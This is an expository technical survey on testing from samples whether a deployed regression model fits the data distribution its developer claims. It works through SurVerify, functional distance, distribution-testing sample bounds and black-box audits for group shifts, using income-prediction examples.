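# Testing from samples whether a deployed regression model matches the data distribution its developer claims

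## The claim, the auditor and the available evidence

A regression model is a formula, fitted to past records, that predicts a number from other facts. Developers often say which population those records came from. Buyers and regulators rely on this claim because a model fitted to one group of people can predict badly for another. An auditor can check the claim by drawing fresh records from the named population and examining the model's predictions for them. The auditor sees only some of the population, so any verdict can be wrong. The statistical theory is about how often this happens and how many records it takes to make errors rare.

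For example, a developer might offer a model that predicts a worker's yearly income and say that its training records were a representative sample of the country's workers. The auditor suspects that the records came from women only.

For example, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built an income dataset from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. They kept people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and earned at least 100 dollars. For 2018 that leaves 1,664,500 records, each with ten input variables, including age, race and sex. Their task is to predict whether income exceeds 50,000 dollars, while the developer's model predicts the amount. They also trained a decision-tree model on one state at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy changed a good deal from state to state and could go up as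 well as down, so an auditor cannot simply look for a drop in accuracy and call the claim false.

### Records, models and losses

Let $x$ be the facts about one worker and $y$ that worker's income. A distribution assigns a probability to every pair $(x, y)$, and picking a worker at random from the whole country draws a pair from one such distribution. The developer names a claimed distribution, $D^*$. The training sample, $S$, consists of the $m$ records the developer actually used, which come from a distribution $D_S$. If the claim is true, $D_S$ and $D^*$ are the same, but the auditor suspects that $D_S$ contains only women.

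The audit sample consists of the auditor's own $n$ records, drawn independently from $D^*$ with the incomes attached. Independently here means that every record comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Interviewing everybody in a household would violate independence, since people who live together tend to have related incomes.

A regression model $f$ turns $x$ into a predicted income $f(x)$, and its squared error on one worker is $(f(x)-y)^2$. On a scale where the highest income is 1, a prediction of 0.5 for a worker who earns 0.3 has a squared error of 0.04. Squaring punishes large misses: one miss of 0.4 costs as much as four misses of 0.2. The mean squared error over a finite list of records is the average loss, which anyone holding the records and the model can compute. The mean over the whole distribution is the expected loss, and an auditor would have to interview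 the entire country to know it exactly. In symbols, the expected loss on the claimed distribution and the average loss on the training sample are

$$L^*(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^*}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big],\qquad \hat L_S(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}(f(x)-y)^2 .$$

If a model was fixed before an independent sample was drawn, its average loss on that sample is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. The training loss tends to be somewhat too low, because the developer chose the model to make that loss small.

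Fitting means choosing from a model class $\mathcal F$, a fixed set of candidate formulas. The deployed model $f_S$ is the candidate with the smallest average loss on the training sample. The reference model $f^*$ is the candidate with the smallest expected loss on the claimed distribution:

$$f_S=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat L_S(f),\qquad f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L^*(f).$$

The reference model $f^*$ can fit the data poorly. If income rises with age and then falls, and the model class contains only straight lines, $f^*$ is the best straight line and still misses the bend. Even an honest developer never quite reaches $f^*$, because they train on $m$ records rather than the whole population. An auditor can therefore sensibly ask only whether $f_S$ is close to $f^*$, as measured by the functional distance, which is the root mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on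 $D^*$.

### A test written for surveys

The central method for this problem comes from research on surveys. In *Dimension Agnostic Testing of Survey Data Credibility through the Lens of Regression*, Basu, Chanda and colleagues (2025) ask when a researcher may trust a regression fitted to a survey that might not represent the population. Their procedure, SurVerify, fits the regression to the survey, draws a few good records from the population, and accepts or rejects the survey based on the regression's loss on those records.

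The same mathematics applies to a developer's claim, with the training sample in place of the survey and the claimed distribution in place of the population. However, a researcher checking a survey has the survey data, fits the model and computes the training loss, whereas an auditor may receive both the model and the loss from the developer, who wants to pass the audit.

One experiment by Basu and colleagues is close to the income case. They drew the survey from the women in the census income data and used the men as the population. This is an extreme version of what the auditor suspects, since the two groups share nobody. In an audit of a claim about all workers, the women in the audit sample would resemble the training sample, so only the men would provide evidence against the developer's claim.

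The guarantees cover three model classes. Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the sum of the squared weights small. Lasso regression instead keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small, which can set some weights to exactly zero and so drop those variables. Kernel regression fits a weighted sum of transformed inputs, where a similarity function between records defines the transformation, so it can fit curves.

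Basu and colleagues keep the weights small by requiring that their norm not exceed 1. The norm is the square root of the summed squares for ridge and the sum of the absolute values for lasso. Statisticians more often add a penalty on the weights to the loss, as *The Field Equations of Penalized non-Parametric Regression* (2025) describes. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) notes that the two forms are equivalent for ridge and lasso. A given penalty on given data corresponds to some limit, though not necessarily 1. The auditor therefore needs to know how strongly the developer penalised the weights to identify which class, and which reference model, the claim is about. Basu and colleagues also assume that incomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1 after rescaling, so no squared error exceeds 4.

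### What the auditor holds

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things a developer might open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the model without its fitted weights, and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model gives firm evidence about the system in use, since the same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Their minimum is black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the weights. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes a further kind, outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's internal evaluation results.

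For a regression model, black-box access to $f_S$ is enough for most of what follows. What an auditor can calculate then depends on what else is available, and three situations matter.

In situation (a), the auditor has both the deployed model and the model the developer claims it is. For example, the developer may have filed a copy with a regulator and now run a service that supposedly uses it. The auditor runs both models on the same workers and averages the squared differences between their predictions. This average directly estimates the squared functional distance between the two models, and computing it doesn't require the workers' incomes, so unlabelled records are enough. The only remaining step is to bound how far a sample average can stray from its expectation, which Hoeffding's inequality does.

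Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, made the same kind of comparison for language models. They compared text from commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with text from the weights Meta had released, and found that the outputs followed a different distribution at 11 of 31 service endpoints. They had to compare whole distributions because a language model's text varies. A regression model gives one number per worker, so the auditor can simply subtract one model's prediction from the other's. Agreement in situation (a) shows only that the deployed model matches the filed copy. If the developer fitted both to data on women alone, they will agree perfectly, whatever data distribution the developer claimed.

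Situation (b) is the typical one. The auditor has the deployed model, an audit sample with incomes, and the training loss that the developer reports, but no second model for comparison. The auditor computes the average loss of $f_S$ on the audit sample and subtracts the reported training loss, which is used as a proxy for the noise floor. The noise floor is the expected squared error that even $f^*$ incurs because ten facts about a worker do not determine an income. The difference estimates the excess loss, which equals the squared functional distance under certain conditions on the noise.

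SurVerify can run in situation (b). The published algorithm takes the whole training sample as input, but uses it only to fit $f_S$ and compute the training loss. The training sample must exceed a minimum size, so the auditor also has to rely on the developer's reported value of $m$. Because the algorithm subtracts the training loss, the developer can make the difference look small by reporting a training loss that is too high.

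In situation (c) the auditor also holds the training sample, and so can recompute the training loss, count the records, and refit the model to check whether the result is $f_S$. In the income case, the column for sex alone might settle the question. It would help less if, for example, the developer had recruited workers through a single online panel and no recorded variable distinguished them from other workers. The auditor would then still have to compare losses, but could use a training loss they had verified.

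Whether an auditor should push for deeper access depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. Queries and computing power mattered more for this task than access to the model's internals. Another task was to detect when the developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, which the developer sometimes did. Access to the internals was decisive for this task.

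The functional distance is also an average over a population, so the first result is probably the better guide for the income audit, at least as long as the developer reports the model's outputs truthfully. That result is only suggestive, because the classifiers had five inputs and used synthetic data, and Goyal and colleagues did not study distance between models.

### Two ways to be wrong

An audit sample can mislead. By bad luck it may contain many workers whose incomes are hard to predict, and an honest model will look poor. Cen and Alur deal with this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a rule that turns evidence into one of two verdicts and that one judges by how often it errs. The test starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only when the evidence against it is strong enough. For the income model, with $d$ for the functional distance between $f_S$ and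 $f^*$, a presumption in the developer's favour reads

$$H_0:\ d^2\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ d^2>\varepsilon .$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest squared functional distance that the auditor will accept. (Cen and Alur use "tolerance" to mean the permitted rate of wrongly rejecting a compliant system.) The null hypothesis includes a tolerance because even an honest developer's $f_S$ differs slightly from $f^*$. If the null hypothesis were exact equality, an auditor with enough records would detect this difference and reject every honest developer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also builds its null hypothesis around a tolerance.

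The presumption also determines who benefits when evidence is thin. Presuming compliance gives the developer a reason to disclose as little as possible, whereas presuming noncompliance requires the developer to provide the evidence. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but they do not name the null hypothesis. A significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, so if the null is that the tool complies, no amount of data can provide a statistically significant confirmation that it does.

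A failure to reject is weak evidence that the model matches the developer's claim. An auditor who interviewed ten workers and demanded strong proof of a mismatch would reject almost no claims, even false ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test of Gao and colleagues to unofficial services selling access to well-known language models, warns against treating a non-rejection as proof that a service provides the model it advertises.

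An auditor whose acceptances are to be reliable must control two errors. A false rejection rejects a model that lies within the tolerance, and a false acceptance accepts one that lies too far away. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) runs two tests side by side, one that can establish a failure and one that can establish a pass. Basu and colleagues use a single test, SurVerify, with two limits. If the training sample is large enough and their assumptions about the noise hold, SurVerify accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the squared functional distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and rejects with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the distance exceeds $5\varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is the error budget, the total probability of a wrong verdict that the auditor allows.

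The range between $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$ is an indifference zone, where either verdict is acceptable. The factor of five is specific to SurVerify, but every test on a finite sample needs such a zone, because models just inside and just outside a limit produce almost identical losses. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and incomes scaled to a maximum of 1, the two limits correspond to typical differences in prediction of 0.1 and about 0.22.

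## What it means for a model to match a distribution

A developer who says that an income model is based on a representative sample of the country's workers may be making any of three claims. The first, history, is that the developer drew the training sample from $D^*$. The second, fit, is that the deployed model $f_S$ predicts nearly the same incomes as the reference model $f^*$, the best of its class for $D^*$. The third, performance, is that the deployed model's expected loss on $D^*$ is no larger than a stated figure. A buyer may need to verify only performance, while a regulator who wants to know whom the developer left out needs to verify history. SurVerify tests fit, which neither implies history nor follows from it.

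### One line, two populations

Suppose schooling is the only input, measured from 0 to 1, and the highest income is 1. Populations A and B each have two equally common levels of schooling, and at each level the two possible incomes are equally likely.

| Population | Schooling | Possible incomes | Mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 or 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 or 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.26 or 0.46 | 0.36 |
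| B | 0.6 | 0.34 or 0.54 | 0.44 |

All four means lie on the line $0.2+0.4x$, so this line is the best linear model for both A and B. Its predictions differ from every income in both populations by 0.1, so its expected loss is 0.01 in each. Yet no combination of schooling and income occurs in both populations.

Suppose a developer trains on an enormous sample from B but claims the sample came from A. The fitted line is practically identical to the reference model for A. Its loss on an audit sample from A is 0.01, the same as the training loss that the developer truthfully reports. A test of fit correctly accepts the model, even though the claim about its training history is false, and drawing more audit records would not change the result. The model that the auditor suspects was trained only on data from women would also pass if the inputs predicted income for women exactly as they do for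 all workers.

Conversely, a model can be far from $f^*$ even when its developer told the truth about the data. Suppose an honest developer draws from A but collects only two records, one at each level of schooling. The fitted line runs through both points. Whatever those two workers earn, the line is off by 0.1 at each end, so its squared functional distance from $f^*$ is 0.01. An auditor who tolerates a squared distance of 0.001 and wants to reject anything above 0.005 should reject this model. With $m$ records split evenly between the two levels, the expected squared distance is $0.02/m$, so two hundred records bring it down to 0.0001, well within the tolerance. A rejection can therefore mean the wrong population or too few records, and the auditor needs to know $m$ to judge which is more likely.

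Performance can also differ from fit. The two-record line has an expected loss of 0.02 on A. If the developer had claimed only a loss below 0.03, the performance claim would be true, but the fit claim would be false at that tolerance. If the developer had claimed a loss below 0.005, even the reference model would not meet it, because the noise floor here is 0.01. Performance is the easiest of the three to check because it involves neither a reference model nor a training loss.

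### Functional distance and FDD

Basu and colleagues define the functional distance between two models $f$ and $g$ on a distribution $D$ as

$$\mathrm{dist}_{D}(f,g)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]} .$$

A disagreement between two models counts in proportion to how common the affected workers are, so the same two models can be far apart on one population and close on another. Suppose the honest developer's two workers earned 0.3 and 0.5, which gives the line $0.3+0.2x$. Its distance from $0.2+0.4x$ is 0.1 on A but 0.02 on B, because everyone's schooling in B is close to where the lines cross.

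From this distance between models Basu and colleagues build one between distributions, the functional distance of distributions or FDD. Write $f_D$ for the model in the class $\mathcal F$ with the smallest expected loss on $D$. Then

$$\mathrm{FDD}^{\mathcal F}_{D^*}(D_1,D_2)=\mathrm{dist}_{D^*}\big(f_{D_1},f_{D_2}\big).$$

The definition uses three distributions. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two being compared, and the auditor compares their best models on workers drawn from $D^*$. In an audit, $D_1$ is $D_S$, the source of the training sample, and $D_2$ is $D^*$ itself.

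FDD leaves out the luck of the draw. It compares $f_{D_S}$, the model that unlimited data from $D_S$ would give, with $f^*$, whereas the deployed model $f_S$ comes from $m$ records. The triangle inequality connects the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{dist}_{D^*}(f_S,f^*)\;\le\;\mathrm{dist}_{D^*}(f_S,f_{D_S})+\mathrm{FDD}^{\mathcal F}_{D^*}(D_S,D^*).$$

The first term on the right is the error from too few records, and the second is the error from the wrong population. For the honest developer with two records, the first term is 0.1 and the second is zero. Basu and colleagues state SurVerify's guarantee in terms of FDD and treat $f_S$ as if it were $f_{D_S}$, which is reasonable only when the training sample is large. Because $f^*$ is unknown, an auditor cannot compute either distance directly and has to use the excess loss instead.

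A distance is a metric if it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only between a thing and itself. FDD inherits the first two properties from the functional distance, provided that the predictions have a finite mean square on $D^*$. It lacks the third, because A and B are different distributions with an FDD of zero. Basu and colleagues fix this by treating all distributions whose best models agree on $D^*$ as a single class, and FDD is a metric on these classes. Two best models count as agreeing even if they differ on workers who never occur in $D^*$. A verdict about FDD can therefore establish only which class the training distribution belongs to, and every distribution in the class of $D^*$ passes equally well.

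The definition also assumes that each distribution has one best model, which can be false in the income case. In a sample of women, the column for sex is constant, so many combinations of an intercept and a weight on sex give identical predictions for every woman but different predictions for men. A penalty on the weights usually selects one combination, but a limit on their norm may not.

### Why the coefficients are a poor guide

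It is tempting to compare two linear models by their weights. Functional distance compares predictions, and the two comparisons can disagree badly.

Suppose two inputs, age and years since leaving school, are scaled so that they differ by exactly 0.02, in either direction, for every worker. One model predicts income as 0.5 times scaled age, and another predicts it as 0.5 times scaled years since leaving school. Their predictions differ by 0.01 for every worker, so the squared functional distance between them is 0.0001, even though someone reading the weights would conclude that income depends on different things in the two models.

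For the opposite case, suppose 100 inputs record whether a worker had a full-time job in each of 100 months, coded $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and nobody's status ever changes. Each worker's 100 entries are then identical. One model gives every month a weight of 0.001 and the other gives every month a weight of 0.006, so each weight differs by only 0.005. These differences add up because a worker's entries all have the same sign. The models predict $\pm0.1$ and $\pm0.6$, so their predictions differ by 0.5 for every worker, a squared distance of 0.25.

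Both results follow from one formula. For linear models with weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\mathrm{dist}_{D}^2=(\theta-\theta')^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[xx^{\top}\big]\,(\theta-\theta').$$

The matrix in the middle describes how the inputs vary together in the population. A difference in weights hardly matters unless the population varies a lot in that direction. This suits a buyer who wants predictions, but not a researcher who wants to know whether age or experience raises income, because a model that gets that wrong can still pass.

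Removing an input can also make two close distributions far apart. Suppose that income, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, equals $0.3x_1+0.3x_2$ plus noise in both the training distribution and the claimed distribution $D^*$. Here $x_1$ is $+1$ for workers with a degree and $-1$ for the rest, and $x_2$ codes full-time work in the same way. The best model on both inputs is the same for both distributions, so FDD is zero. But in $D^*$ the two inputs are independent and evenly split, while in the training distribution they agree for nine workers in ten. A customer who refits the model on education alone gets a weight of 0.3 from $D^*$ and 0.54 from the training distribution, where workers with a degree are also more likely to work full time. The two models' predictions differ by 0.24 for every worker, so the squared distance is 0.0576, which exceeds the rejection limit of 0.05 for a tolerance of 0.01.

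Basu and colleagues note this weakness and recommend running SurVerify again on whichever variables the smaller model uses. The auditor can use the same sample for several such checks, as long as they divide the total allowed probability of error among them.

### Testing whether the distributions are equal

If a model's fit cannot show what data it was trained on, an auditor who holds the training sample might test directly whether $D_S$ and $D^*$ are the same distribution. This problem has been studied for decades, and for the common measures of difference between distributions, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

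The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For A and B it takes its maximum value of 1. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, set out what it costs to test when there are $k$ possible outcomes. They use the $\ell_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation. If the tester knows the reference distribution exactly and has to tell equality from a distance of at least $b$, the cost is of order $\sqrt{k}/b^2$ records. If both distributions are unknown and the tester has only samples, it is of order

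$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{k}}{b^{2}},\ \frac{k^{2/3}}{b^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

Comparing a training sample with an audit sample is a problem of this kind. A tester needs more samples if it must also accept distributions that are close but unequal. If it must accept distributions at up to half the distance at which it must reject, the number of samples needed rises to order $k/\log k$.

With $d$ yes/no facts about each worker, there are $k=2^d$ possible outcomes. The following table shows only how fast the required number of samples grows, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on distance.

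| Yes/no facts | Known reference, $\sqrt{k}$ | Two samples, $k^{2/3}$ | With tolerance, $k/\log k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 102 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 10,000 | about 76,000 |
| 50 | 34 million | 11 billion | 32 trillion |

Basu and colleagues give only the number of samples needed to test total variation with tolerance. That is the fair comparison with SurVerify, which also has a tolerance, but a test of exact equality needs far fewer samples, though still exponentially many in $d$. Their formula for continuous variables cut into bins of width $w$ is missing a minus sign in the exponent. There are $w^{-d}$ bins, so the test needs on the order of $w^{-d}/(d\log(1/w))$ samples, whereas the printed formula implies that fewer samples are needed as variables are added.

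A claim of history also needs some tolerance, because in practice even an honest developer and the auditor will have reached slightly different people. Canonne and colleagues found that a tester with a known reference can tolerate a distance of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $b/k^{1/4}$, whichever is smaller, without needing more samples. With 20 yes/no facts ($k=2^{20}$) and $b=0.5$, this is about 0.001, which is too small to allow for the differences that any realistic survey would produce.

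The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Moving workers from an income of 0.30 to 0.31 adds little to this distance, whereas total variation ignores how close the two incomes are. *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance* (Do Ba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) gives the number of records needed for $d$ variables that each range from 0 to 1. Estimating the distance to within $r$ takes about $(1/r)^{d}$ records. Testing whether two distributions are equal or more than $r$ apart takes about $(1/r)^{2d/3}$ records when both are sampled and $(1/r)^{d/2}$ when one is known. The paper also proves that no method can improve on these last two exponents in high dimension. For ten variables and $r=0.1$, the three formulas give roughly 10 billion,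 5 million and 100,000 records, again ignoring constant factors.

Basu and colleagues instead cite Lei (2018), *Convergence and Concentration of Empirical Measures under Wasserstein Distance*, for a requirement of at least $r^{-d}$ records. But Lei's theorem is an upper bound. In high dimension, the expected distance between a sample of $n$ records and its source is at most of order $n^{-1/d}$, so about $r^{-d}$ records are enough to reproduce the source to within $r$. The exponents for testing are smaller because a test does not have to reproduce the source. The number of records a test needs is still exponential in $d$, but this follows from the lower bounds of Do Ba and colleagues.

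The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages, over the first distribution, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) proves that estimating KL divergence to within $r$ for data with $d$ variables takes about $r^{-d}$ records in the worst case, for densities that are bounded above and away from zero on a region whose edges the statistician does not know. Basu and colleagues quote this figure correctly. For densities that are smooth everywhere and have thin tails, such as normal distributions, the number of records needed falls to about $r^{-(d+2)/2}$. With ten variables and $r=0.1$, that means about a million records instead of 10 billion.

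These limits apply to estimation, and those for testing are worse. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, showed that without further assumptions, no finite number of records is enough to distinguish $p=q$ from a large Kullback-Leibler divergence. An outcome with almost no probability under $q$ can make the divergence arbitrarily large, yet be so rare under $p$ that it never appears in the sample. Testing becomes possible if the tester uses the divergence only to define which distributions are close enough to accept, and total variation to define which to reject, but it still needs at least order $k/\log k$ records.

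SurVerify avoids these problems by testing a weaker condition. Once the model is fixed, each worker contributes one squared error, and the auditor only has to estimate the mean of these errors. The size of the audit sample therefore doesn't depend on how many inputs the model uses.

### Distributions seen by limited distinguishers

Between a test of one model's error and a test of full equality lies a compromise: compare the distributions only on a fixed list of questions. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, worked out what this costs. A distinguisher is a rule $g$ that returns 1 or 0 for each record, such as "a woman over 50 without a degree". For a class $\mathcal G$ of such rules, the fooling distance between two distributions is the largest gap in how often any rule in the class returns 1:

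$$\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal G}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=1]\Big| .$$

If $\mathcal G$ contains every possible rule, this is the total variation distance. With a smaller class, different distributions can be at distance zero, as with FDD, but not always the same pairs. For example, FDD between A and B is zero, but the rule "schooling between 0.2 and 0.8" never holds in A and always holds in B, so any class containing it puts them at distance 1. The rule "is a woman" also distinguishes an all-female training sample from the country's workers, about half of whom are women, whatever the best models look like. This measure is more suitable for a claim of history, but the auditor needs the training records to use it.

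The tester of Bun and colleagues must accept, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the unknown distribution equals the reference, and reject with the same probability if the fooling distance exceeds $r$. Their bounds on its cost rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of rules can match pure noise. Draw $m$ records from $D$, toss a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each, and let $g^{\pm}$ be the rule with its answers written as $+1$ and $-1$. The complexity is the expected agreement between the coins and the rule that happens to suit them best:

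$$\mathcal R_m(\mathcal G,D)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,g^{\pm}(x_i)\right|\right].$$

A class with one rule has a complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt m$, because the coin tosses average out. If the class contains every rule and no two records are alike, some rule matches the coin tosses perfectly, so the complexity is 1 however many records there are.

By the upper bound, if $\mathcal R_m(\mathcal G,P_{\mathrm{ref}})\le r/16$, then $m$ records plus on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/r^2$ more are enough. The tester first estimates the complexity from the sample. If the estimate is too high, the tester rejects, because a sample from the reference distribution would have low complexity. Otherwise, the sample frequencies are close to the true ones for all rules in the class at once, and the tester compares them with the reference frequencies. The bound also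 holds for two unknown distributions if at least one has low complexity, so it applies to a training sample and an audit sample.

The lower bound is that if the complexity is still above $4r$ at some $m$ not too small compared with $1/r^2$, any tester that is right 99% of the time needs at least order $\sqrt m$ records. To prove this, Bun and colleagues draw $m$ records from the reference distribution and split them at random into two groups. Because the class can match random labels, some rule in it distinguishes the groups, so at least one group, treated as a distribution, is far from the reference. The tester then receives records drawn at random from that group. With far fewer than $\sqrt m$ draws, the sample will probably contain no repeated records. Without repeats, it looks exactly like data from the reference, so the tester has no basis for rejecting it.

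When the upper bound is 10,000 records, the lower bound may be only 100. Better proofs cannot close this gap in general, because some classes need a number of records near the upper bound and others need a number near the lower bound. For example, rules that check whether one variable falls in any of $s$ intervals need on the order of $\sqrt s$ records rather than $s$.

Even the upper bound requires far fewer records than testing total variation. It is of order $v/r^2$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of records that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that compare a weighted sum of $d$ inputs with a threshold have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than exponentially. These bounds don't cover computing time, which can be prohibitive because the tester has to search the whole class for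 the worst rule. The definition also guarantees acceptance only when the distributions are exactly equal. Bun and colleagues apply their testers to PAC verification, in which someone with few records checks a model supplied by a party they do not trust.

### Inferring the training data from the model

Often the auditor has no training records, only black-box access to the model. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) asked whether this access is enough to judge a claim about the distribution a model was trained on. In their game, a challenger tosses a coin to choose between the proper distribution $D$ and an alternative $D'$, draws a training set from the chosen distribution, and trains a model on it. The auditor knows $D$, the learning algorithm and the size of the training set, but not $D'$. She can query the model freely, and wins if she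 correctly guesses the result of the toss.

The alternative of interest is a group shift, where the records within each group follow the same distribution under $D$ and $D'$ but the groups' shares differ. Training on women only is an extreme case.

The method relies on overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to do better near the records it was trained on. The auditor trains her own "shadow" model on data from $D$. She then trains a simple classifier to tell the audited model from the shadow model by how well each performs on batches of queries. If the audited model's training data contained no women, it will do better than the shadow model near its many male training records and worse on women. The classifier's guesses will then be better than chance on men and worse than chance on women. These effects may cancel in the overall success rate, so the auditor looks at the difference in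 success rate between the groups.

To learn how large a difference arises by chance, she repeats the exercise with models she knows came from $D$. Juarez and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of these honest models fail. They compared the method with a naive audit based only on the gap in the model's accuracy between the groups. In two of their tasks, the proper training set was split evenly between the groups, and they varied the favoured group's share. One task was to classify Californians' incomes from census data, with men favoured. The other, a regression problem, was to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with white patients favoured over Asian patients. The table gives the percentage of shifted models that each audit caught.

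| Favoured group's share | Income: shadow audit | Income: naive audit | Dose: shadow audit | Dose: naive audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 82 | 63 |
| 80% | 41 | 0 | 38 | 17 |
| 70% | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 60% | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Since one in ten models trained as claimed also fails, the results in the bottom row are hardly better than chance. The audit detects groups that are missing or nearly missing, but usually not milder imbalances. The naive audit failed on income because a model trained only on men classified women's incomes about as accurately as men's (78.7% against 79.0% correct), and classified women's more accurately once the training set contained a few women. The naive audit did better than the shadow audit on one task, recognising gender from face photographs with non-white people left out, where it caught 99% of the shifted models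 and the shadow audit caught 64%.

Juarez and colleagues also checked that other kinds of change do not make models fail the audit. When they mixed in faces from a second collection but kept the ages balanced, 8% of models failed, about the same rate as for honestly described models. They did not estimate how common group shifts are among real models. Without that figure, an auditor cannot say how likely it is that a failed model had a skewed training set.

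This approach uses information that a test of fit discards. Lines fitted to samples from A and B approach the same limit as the samples grow, but at any given sample size, the slope of a line fitted to B is typically five times as far from that limit, because schooling varies less in B. In principle, then, the small deviation of $f_S$ from the best line gives some evidence of which distribution it was trained on. To use that evidence, the auditor would have to know the best line more precisely than the developer's sample determines it. Juarez and colleagues audited neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, which overfit noticeably. A ridge regression with ten inputs and hundreds of thousands of records barely overfits, so the method would probably find little in it.

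Later work on language models controls errors more firmly but answers a narrower question. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests whether particular documents were in a model's training data. The method scores each document by how well the model predicts its text, then compares the score with those of documents known to have been left out. The rate of false accusations for a single document stays below a chosen level, even in small samples, as long as tested documents that were not used in training are interchangeable with the known left-out ones. Another procedure produces a list of suspected documents and limits the expected share of wrong entries.

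This condition is hard to meet. In one of their case studies, the presumed training books date from 2021 or earlier and the comparison books from 2023, so a difference in scores could reflect the age of the books. In the analogous test of the income model, the auditor would check whether particular workers were in the training sample, and would need to compare them with workers who certainly were not. Finding some women in the sample would refute a claim that the developer used only men, but it would not show whether women made up half of the sample or a tenth.

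## From prediction error to distance: the noise floor

The auditor has no copy of the reference model $f^*$, so SurVerify infers the distance from the deployed model's loss on the audit sample. It subtracts the training loss and accepts the model if the difference is at most $3\varepsilon$. This requires prediction error to split into distance plus noise floor, which it does under weak conditions. It also requires the training loss to equal the noise floor of a population that the developer may never have sampled, a requirement that can easily fail.

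### Splitting the loss

Let $\eta=y-f^*(x)$ be the residual of the reference model, the part of a worker's income that it misses. The deployed model's error on the same worker is

$$f_S(x)-y=\big(f_S(x)-f^*(x)\big)-\eta .$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the claimed distribution gives

$$L^*(f_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-f^*(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-f^*(x))\,\eta\big].$$

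The first term on the right is the squared functional distance $d^2$. The second is the expected loss of $f^*$, which is the noise floor; call it $\nu^*$. The last is a cross term, and if it is zero,

$$L^*(f_S)=d^2+\nu^* .$$

This is Lemma 4 of Basu and colleagues. It makes the excess loss, $L^*(f_S)-\nu^*$, equal to the squared distance.

The example of the honest developer with two records illustrates this cancellation. In population A, the reference line $0.2+0.4x$ is 0.1 too high for half the workers and 0.1 too low for the other half. The developer's line, $0.3+0.2x$, is 0.1 above the reference line at one level of schooling and 0.1 below it at the other. At each level, the product of this difference and the residual is $+0.01$ for half the workers and $-0.01$ for the rest, so the cross term is zero. The expected loss of the developer's line is therefore the squared distance of 0.01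 plus the noise floor of 0.01, or 0.02.

### When the cross term vanishes

In the simplest case, the reference model predicts the mean income at every combination of inputs. Its residuals average zero among workers with the same inputs, so the cross term is zero for any $f_S$. Basu and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the inputs.

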